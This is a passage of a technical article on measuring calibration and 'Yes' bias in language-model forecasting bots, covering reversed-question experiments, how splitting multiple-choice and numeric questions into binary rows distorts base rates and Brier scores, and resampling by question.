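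Controls suggest that misreading isn't the main cause when the wording is plain. Cho and Koshiyama included fifteen items that stated the relevant probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate. Every model's average excess on these items was zero, so the models could reverse a probability correctly when they didn't have to estimate it.

The other control avoids the word "not". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. They asked whether a label was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two was correct. The last two questions mean the same thing. Qwen3.8-27B gave too little probability to both when the researchers read its preference from the first word of its answer, so the word "not" can't have been the only cause.

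### From classification to forecasting

The same experiment suggests caution in applying classification results to forecasting bots, because the direction of Qwen's lean depended on how it gave its answer. Li and colleagues obtained the model's probabilities for the same 480 pairs in two ways. One method used the chance that the model's next word would be "yes" or "no", and the other asked the model to write down a probability. The average pair excess was −26 points with the first method, a strong lean towards "No", and +5 points with the second, a slight lean towards "Yes".

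Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average excess was also +5 points, and its typical inconsistency was about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce. Jev's results show that r can retain part of a wording effect. With three labels, the average probability should be 33.3% for a label and 66.7% for its negation. Jev's averages were 38.0% and about 67.4%, so nearly all the excess was in the affirmative questions. Its average r was about 35.3%, 2 points above the expected 33.3%.

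Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and they often lean toward "Yes" on one task and "No" on another. The table gives each lean in points, with a plus sign for "Yes". The sizes aren't comparable between columns, because the first column uses probabilities and the others use shares of answers or differences in accuracy.

| Model | Probabilities in invented scenarios | Scientific claims | Agreeing and disagreeing on legal texts | Logic problems |
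|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13 | +84 | +30 | |
| GPT-5.4 | +10 | +24 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13 | | | −34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6 | | | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −8 | | | +10 |

Llama 3.3-70B leaned towards "Yes" everywhere, but all three models tested on both invented scenarios and logic problems changed direction between the two. A model's lean in classification is therefore weak evidence about its lean in forecasting. The experiments in which models write a probability are closest to what bots do. In these, most models leaned towards the named outcome, but usually only enough to raise a forecast by 2 to 8 points. In the 2024 study of 31 questions, the models' forecasts averaged about 15 points above the human crowd's, so a wording effect of this size would explain at most about half of the difference. The models in that study were older, though, and their wording effect may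 have been larger.

None of these experiments gives the average pair excess, with its sign, for bots on real forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues released their forecasts, so anyone can calculate it for the models of 2024. The maker of a current bot could reuse the news summary from the original question and run the forecasting prompt a few more times with the question reversed. The resolution criteria and any hints in the prompt would need reversing too. For example, Metaculus's standard prompt includes a statement that the resolution criteria have not yet been satisfied, which correctly suggests "No" if nothing changes on a question about whether something will happen. The answer to the reversed question is "Yes" if nothing changes, so leaving the statement in could lower the second forecast and hide a "Yes" bias.

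## Splitting multiple-choice and numeric questions into "Yes" or "No" outcomes

Calibration plots and logistic recalibration both need "Yes" or "No" outcomes, so analysts often split multiple-choice and numeric questions into such outcomes before they measure anything. Exactly one of a question and its reverse must come true, and the same holds for the options in a multiple-choice question, such as which of five parties will win an election. A numeric question has no natural set of outcomes, so an analyst can split it into as many as they like. Each resulting outcome, with its forecast, is called a split row. The way questions are split changes the share of rows that resolve "Yes", and it can create, hide or reverse an apparent "Yes" bias.

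### One "Yes" among several options

Splitting a multiple-choice question with k options produces k "Yes"-or-"No" questions, exactly one of which resolves "Yes". The base rate of "Yes" is therefore 1/k (20% with five options, 10% with ten), whichever option is correct.

If the forecaster divides 100% among the k options, the average forecast is also 1/k, so the mean gap is always zero. This holds for an expert, for a forecaster who always bets on the option listed first, and for one who gives 20% to each of five options. The last forecaster needs no knowledge of the questions to get a perfect calibration plot, with a single point on the diagonal.

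Other faults still show up in the plot, but the intercept of the logistic equation can make them look like a "Yes" or "No" bias. Suppose a forecaster gives its favourite of five options 60% and the others 10% each, but the favourite wins 40% of the time and each other option wins 15% of the time. The forecaster is overconfident, though its average forecast matches the base rate of 20%. Fitting the equation to the split rows gives a = −0.61 and b = 0.51, so an option forecast at 50% would win about 35% of the time. The negative intercept here comes from overconfidence, because a forecaster whose probabilities sum to 100% can't favour "Yes" overall. The fitted curve crosses the diagonal at about 22%, close to the 20% that a forecaster with no information would give each option. Underconfidence makes the intercept positive, as it did for the simulated forecaster that hedged towards 20%.

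### Asking about each option separately

The sum is no longer fixed if the forecaster answers a separate question about each option. For a complete set of k options:

mean gap = (sum of the forecasts − 1) / k

If the forecasts for five options sum to 140%, they average 28%, which is 8 points above the base rate of 20%. This gap comes from the forecaster, and luck can't explain it, because exactly one option will win whatever happens. With two options, the gap between the average forecast and the base rate is half the amount by which the forecasts' sum exceeds 100%.

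With more than two options, however, a sum above 100% doesn't prove a "Yes" bias, because hedging towards 50% can also cause it. If each of five options has a true chance of 20%, a forecaster that halves the log-odds gives each one 33%, for a sum of 167%. Dividing the log-odds by about 1.47 produces the sum of 140%. Also asking whether each option will not happen can separate the two explanations. A hedging forecaster that gives an option 28% gives its reverse 72%, for a total of 100%, while a forecaster that adds 8 points to every answer gives 28% and 88%, for a total of 116%.

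*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested both kinds of set. It started with 1,587 ForecastBench questions and used Claude Opus 4.7 to write related ones, including reversed versions and, for 369 questions, alternatives that covered every other possible outcome. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each question separately. The average squared difference between the summed probabilities and 1 was 0.047 for a question and its reverse, a typical miss of 22 percentage points, and 0.224 for sets of three or more options, a typical miss of 47 points.

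Most of the inconsistency was random within pairs but not within longer sets. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster reduced the squared miss by 76% for pairs but only 21% for longer sets. Averaging several runs therefore makes a bot much more coherent about a question and its reverse, but helps much less with a list of options.

Squared misses have no sign, but another experiment in the same paper makes it possible to recover the direction. The researchers multiplied every forecast by the same number, c, to see whether lower forecasts would be better. Their measure of inconsistency between nested thresholds, which must shrink by exactly that factor, fell by 4.94%, so c was about 0.951. If E is the average squared miss before the change and E′ is the average afterwards, then:

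average sum = [1 − E′ − c²(1 − E)] / [2c(1 − c)]

For longer sets, E = 0.2237 and E′ = 0.1787, so the forecasts summed to about 128% on average. For pairs, E = 0.0468 and E′ = 0.0421, so they summed to about 103%. GPT-5.1's paired forecasts on real forecasting questions therefore exceeded 100% by roughly 3 points on average, which means wording raised each forecast by only about 1.5 points.

A wording effect that small explains little of the 28-point excess on longer sets, since it would add about 6 points to a set of four options. Hedging towards 50% could explain much of the rest, because it raises unlikely options without changing a pair's total. The model may also have found several options plausible when it considered each one alone. The paper's test of stretching forecasts away from 50% is inconclusive. Stretching increased the overall inconsistency by 28%, but that figure covers both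 pairs and longer sets, and stretching also magnifies random disagreement within pairs.

Making the forecasts add up is easy but doesn't necessarily make them much better. Moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile them itself made the score 4.0% worse.

### Pooling split rows with binary questions

Split rows can hide a bias that is obvious on ordinary binary questions. Suppose a bot answers 100 binary questions, of which 33 resolve "Yes", and its forecasts average 43%. It also answers 50 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and its probabilities for each question sum to 100%.

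| | Rows | Resolved "Yes" | Base rate | Average forecast | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary questions | 100 | 33 | 33% | 43% | +10 points |
| Multiple-choice questions, split | 250 | 50 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Pooled | 350 | 83 | 23.7% | 26.6% | +2.9 points |

The bot's forecasts on binary questions are as high as before, but the pooled gap is less than a third as large. Multiple-choice questions make up a third of the questions but five-sevenths of the rows. If a tournament adds such questions and pools the rows, its bots will appear to have become less biased.

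Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions to its tournaments in early 2025. According to Metaculus, the 2024 tournaments had only binary questions, some of them recast from numeric or multiple-choice ones. The tournament for the first quarter of 2025 had 424 questions, of which 57% were binary, 22% multiple-choice and 21% numeric. If each multiple-choice question had five options, splitting them would have produced about 465 rows, compared with about 240 binary questions. Pooling the two would have shrunk a 10-point gap on the binary questions to 3.4 points.

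Metaculus avoided this problem by having bots submit whole distributions and by reporting scores for each type of question. Relative to the Pros, the bot team scored −9.8 on 48 binary questions, −8.7 on 20 numeric ones and −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice ones. A score of −37.5 means that the bots typically gave the winning option about 69% of the probability that the Pros gave it. Multiple-choice questions made up about 26% of the questions but accounted for more than half of the bots' deficit. Metaculus warns that the samples are small, and suggests that the new question types may be one reason why the bots seemed to fall further behind that quarter.

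Recast questions are also a reason to be cautious about older calibration results. Metaculus doesn't say how many of its 2024 questions were recast, and Halawi and colleagues' test set included some multiple-choice questions that the platforms had already split. Because the bots answered these as separate binary questions, their probabilities did not have to sum to 100%, so recast questions could either add to an apparent "Yes" bias or dilute it.

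### Numeric questions and the choice of threshold

Splitting a numeric question involves more choices, because the analyst picks the thresholds and the direction of the wording. Suppose a forecaster predicts a quantity with a normal distribution centred on 120, with a standard deviation of 20. For thresholds of 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160, the forecaster's probabilities that the quantity will exceed them are 98%, 84%, 50%, 16% and 2%. The outcome is 110, which exceeds only the thresholds of 80 and 100.

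| Each row asks whether the quantity... | Rows | Base rate | Average forecast | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceeds the threshold | 5 | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| is at or below the threshold | 5 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| falls in one of the six ranges between thresholds | 6 | 17% | 17% | 0 |

One forecast and one outcome can therefore seem to show a lean towards "Yes", a lean towards "No" or no lean at all. The only real error is that the forecaster's central estimate was 10 units too high. If the thresholds are evenly spaced and cover the likely values, this error equals the mean gap on the "exceeds" rows multiplied by the number of thresholds and the spacing between them. Here, that is 0.10 × 5 × 20 = 10 units.

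Adding thresholds that the quantity is very unlikely to reach makes the forecaster look better. Five more at 180, 200, 220, 240 and 260 lower the base rate from 40% to 20% and the mean gap from 10 points to 5. Prediction markets often have long lists of thresholds like these. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* cites a Polymarket question on what price Bitcoin would hit in May 2026, with options from below $30,000 to above $150,000. These outcomes can overlap, because a price that falls below $30,000 has also fallen below $35,000. The base rate therefore isn't fixed in advance, whereas it is for a list of exclusive options.

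### The cryptocurrency thresholds

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus used thresholds on purpose to test whether bots and Pros respond properly to the size of what a question asks about. For example, it asked for the probability that on September 29 the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be:

- A: more than $1.5 trillion
- B: more than $2 trillion
- C: more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion

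B and C are the only two ways for A to happen, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities for B and C add up to its probability for A. Metaculus found that across questions like these, the Pros' median forecasts for the parts summed to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole. The ratio was 1.24 for the team of top bots, and most individual bots did considerably worse. Metaculus calls this scope insensitivity, meaning that the bots don't lower their probabilities enough when a question covers a narrower range. Part of the difference may arise because bots usually answer each question in a separate prompt, whereas a person can compare related questions.

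Hedging explains a ratio of 1.24 at least as well as a "Yes" bias does. Suppose the true chances are 90% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C. A forecaster that hedges by halving the log-odds gives 75%, 55% and 40%, which produces a ratio of 1.26 without any preference for "Yes". A constant "Yes" bias would have to add 18 points to every forecast to produce a ratio of 1.24 with a forecast of 75% for A. Wording effects in the reversal experiments were much smaller, though those experiments mostly used newer models.

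The three questions also show how closely split rows can depend on each other. If the total ends above $1.5 trillion, exactly two of the three resolve "Yes", and otherwise none do. The base rate for the group can therefore only be 67% or 0%.

### Cutting at the forecaster's own percentiles

An analyst can use the forecast's percentiles as thresholds instead of choosing their own. The forecaster above has a 20th percentile of about 103, so it gives a 20% chance to an outcome at or below 103. On another question, its 20th percentile might be 4 million barrels or 2.1% inflation. If the forecaster is calibrated, about 20% of outcomes fall at or below its 20th percentile, whatever the units.

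The probability integral transform applies this idea to every percentile at once. It replaces each outcome with the share of probability that the forecast placed at or below it. For the outcome of 110, that share is 31%. A calibrated forecaster's shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a fifth below 20%, another fifth between 20% and 40%, and so on. Faults in the forecasts make the spread uneven in recognisable ways, which the table shows for bell-shaped forecasts.

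| Forecaster | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overconfident (true spread is 1.5 times the forecast's) | 29% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 29% |
| Underconfident (true spread is two-thirds of the forecast's) | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 37% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 9% |

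The transform removes the labels "Yes" and "No" from the analysis. It still shows whether the forecaster's estimates are too high or too low, and whether its range is too narrow or too wide. Overestimating quantities is different from a "Yes" bias, although the two look alike if every row is a question about whether the quantity exceeds a threshold.

The method needs a full distribution, or at least several percentiles, from the forecaster. It also measures only calibration, so someone who always submits the historical distribution of a quantity may produce perfectly even shares without knowing anything about the current situation. Quantities that take only a few whole-number values need an adjustment, because a single value can hold much of the forecast's probability.

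### How ForecastBench turns time series into binary questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) doesn't collect distributions, so its results depend on the thresholds in its question templates. Its automated system takes half of the standard questions from forecasting platforms and generates the other half from five datasets. In one template, the question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In another, it is whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the forecast's due date.

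The templates don't all use "Yes" for the same kind of outcome. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025. One question asks whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a swimming world record a month later, so "Yes" means nothing changes. Another asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its average over the past year, so "Yes" means an increase.

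*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* calculated how often each type of question resolved "Yes". The last column below adds the mean gap of a forecaster that always answers 50%.

| Question type | Resolved "Yes" | Mean gap of constant 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict events rise tenfold | 0% | +50 points |
| Chess player's rating rises by at least 1% | 1% | +49 |
| Conflict events rise at all | 23% | +27 |
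| US economic series (FRED) | 42% | +8 |
| International statistics (DBnomics) | 56% | −6 |
| Share prices (Yahoo Finance) | 58% | −8 |
| Chess player's world ranking | 68% | −18 |
| Swimmer still holds a world record | 99% | −49 |

The same uninformed forecaster would seem to have an extreme "Yes" bias on chess ratings and an equally extreme "No" bias on swimming records. In a pool with equal numbers of both questions, its mean gap would be zero. The two conflict templates differ only in their threshold, and raising it from any increase to a tenfold increase lowers the base rate from 23% to 0%.

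The 23% is well below half, probably because violence comes in bursts. A few bad months raise a country's yearly average above its typical month, and many countries record no riots in most months, so a count above the average is unusual. By contrast, a threshold at today's share price gives nearly even odds, and no method the study tested did better than chance on those questions.

Most questions from forecasting platforms in the study's sample also resolved "No". Of the 74 questions from Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 11 (15%) resolved "Yes". ForecastBench scores platform questions and data questions separately and then averages the two scores, which is better than pooling the questions. But the data questions still have base rates ranging from 0% to 99%, so we could learn little about any forecaster from a single mean gap across all of them.

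### Resampling by question

Rows split from the same question are not independent, and ForecastBench produces many of them. Each data question requires forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In the original design, half of the questions were combinations of two others, and each combination required probabilities for four results: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. A combination of two data questions therefore needs four probabilities for each of the eight dates, or 32. A set of 1,000 questions with 250 standard platform questions, 250 standard data questions, 250 combinations of platform questions and 250 combinations of data questions requires 250 × (1 + 8 + 4 + 32) = 11,250 forecasts. The outcomes of the 500 standard questions determine how all 11,250 resolve, because the combinations reuse those questions.

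The eight dates in the Abbeville question don't give eight independent outcomes, because each row compares a later temperature with the one on July 21, 2024. If that day was hot even for July, most or all of the eight rows resolve "No". A forecaster that gave each row 50% would then look strongly biased towards "Yes" because of one hot day.

Resampling by question gives a more accurate margin of error than resampling individual rows, which would treat the eight Abbeville outcomes as separate evidence. A computer draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all of each question's rows together, until it has as many questions as it started with. It then recalculates the mean gap or the intercept, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

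Treating rows from the same question as independent can make an interval too narrow or too wide. With 100 numeric questions like the earlier example, each cut at five thresholds, it gives the mean gap a standard error of 1.5 points across the 500 rows. The correct standard error is 2.1 points, because an unexpectedly high outcome turns several rows into "Yes" at once. For multiple-choice questions the interval is too wide, because a "Yes" on one option guarantees a "No" on the others. In the pooled set of 350 rows, treating rows as independent gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gap of 2.9 points could easily be due to chance. Resampling by question gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, which puts the gap 2.1 standard errors from zero, the same as for the binary questions alone.

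Karger and colleagues treated questions as independent. They acknowledge that this could make them overconfident about differences between models, though they find the variety of topics and sources reassuring. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* split 200 data questions into 591 rows. It resampled whole questions when comparing versions of its own system but individual rows when comparing the system with its rivals, so the margins of error in the comparison with rivals may be too narrow. If the correlation between rows from the same question were 0.5, the 591 rows would carry about as much information as 300 independent ones.

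*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* resampled each question together with the related ones written for it. But it treated questions about the same data series on different dates as separate, so some dependence remained.

The outcomes of different questions can also share a cause, such as a heatwave that affects every French weather station. When the data cover many rounds of questions, resampling whole rounds accounts for this as well. A simpler precaution is to limit the number of related questions in the set. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) keeps at most two questions from each series in KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

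### Why Brier scores on split rows are low for everyone

Splitting a question into many options makes the Brier score look better even if the forecaster has no information about the answer. A forecaster that gives each of k options a probability of 1/k has a score equal to the uncertainty term, 1/k × (1 − 1/k), which shrinks as k grows.

| Options | Brier score of equal shares |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 |
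| 3 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.048 |

With ten options, an ignorant forecaster scores 0.090, which would be excellent on most sets of binary questions. The score is this low because most of the rows are options that don't win, and a low forecast on each of them adds almost no error.

In Karger and colleagues' results, for example, superforecasters scored 0.096 on the standard questions and 0.076 when the comparison also included combination questions. The superforecasters had not forecast the combinations themselves. The researchers calculated those forecasts by multiplying the probabilities for the two component questions, as if the events were independent. The superforecasters' score therefore improved by about a fifth without any new judgement, and the general public's score improved in the same way, from 0.121 to 0.096.

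The models didn't benefit from this. The best score was 0.122 on the standard questions and 0.130, from a different model, with combinations included. Karger and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at combinations. The models could have lost the advantage by giving too much probability to each of the four results, as GPT-5.1 did with sets of options, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

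Templates with extreme base rates also lead to low scores. Answering 1% to every question about chess ratings scores about 0.010, while answering 58% to every question about share prices scores about 0.244. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a baseline that gave each template's past rate scored 0.174 on the data questions, compared with 0.250 for answering 50% every time. The study's full system, with web search and statistical tools, scored 0.139, so the base rates alone were enough for about two-thirds of the full system's improvement over answering 50%. In a separate analysis of twelve configurations, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between methods for less than 3%.

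Dividing the score by the uncertainty term makes results from different kinds of question easier to compare. A score of 0.144 is 42% better than the best constant answer when half of the questions resolve "Yes", but only 10% better on rows from five-option questions.

### Reporting results from split questions

A mean gap or a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how the rows were produced. The report should give separate results for binary, multiple-choice and numeric questions, along with each group's base rate and the rule that produced its rows. If the rule uses thresholds, the report should state their values, who chose them and whether "Yes" meant above or below. If one group contains templates with very different base rates, as ForecastBench's data questions do, each template needs its own line.

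The most useful statistic also depends on the type of question. For multiple-choice questions with a single forecast that sums to 100%, the mean gap is uninformative, so it is better to compare the average probability of the favourite with how often the favourite won. If the forecaster answered about each option separately, the report should include the average sum of those probabilities. For numeric questions, the analyst can count how often the outcome exceeded the forecaster's median.

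The table shows how this might look for an invented bot. The margins are 95% intervals with each question counted once.

| Type | Questions | Splitting rule | Base rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100 | None | 33% | Forecasts average 43%, a gap of +10 points (±9) |
| Multiple-choice | 50 | One row for each of five options; forecasts sum to 100% | 20% | Favourites average 60% and win 40% of the time (±14) |
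| Numeric | 40 | One row per question: does the outcome exceed the bot's median? | 30% | 12 of 40 outcomes exceed the median, against an expected 20 (±6) |

Only the result for binary questions could indicate a "Yes" bias, and checking whether hedging explains it would require looking at the bot's forecasts above and below 50%. On multiple-choice questions, the bot was overconfident in favourites, and on numeric questions its estimates were too high. Pooling all the rows would have combined these three different faults into one small gap.
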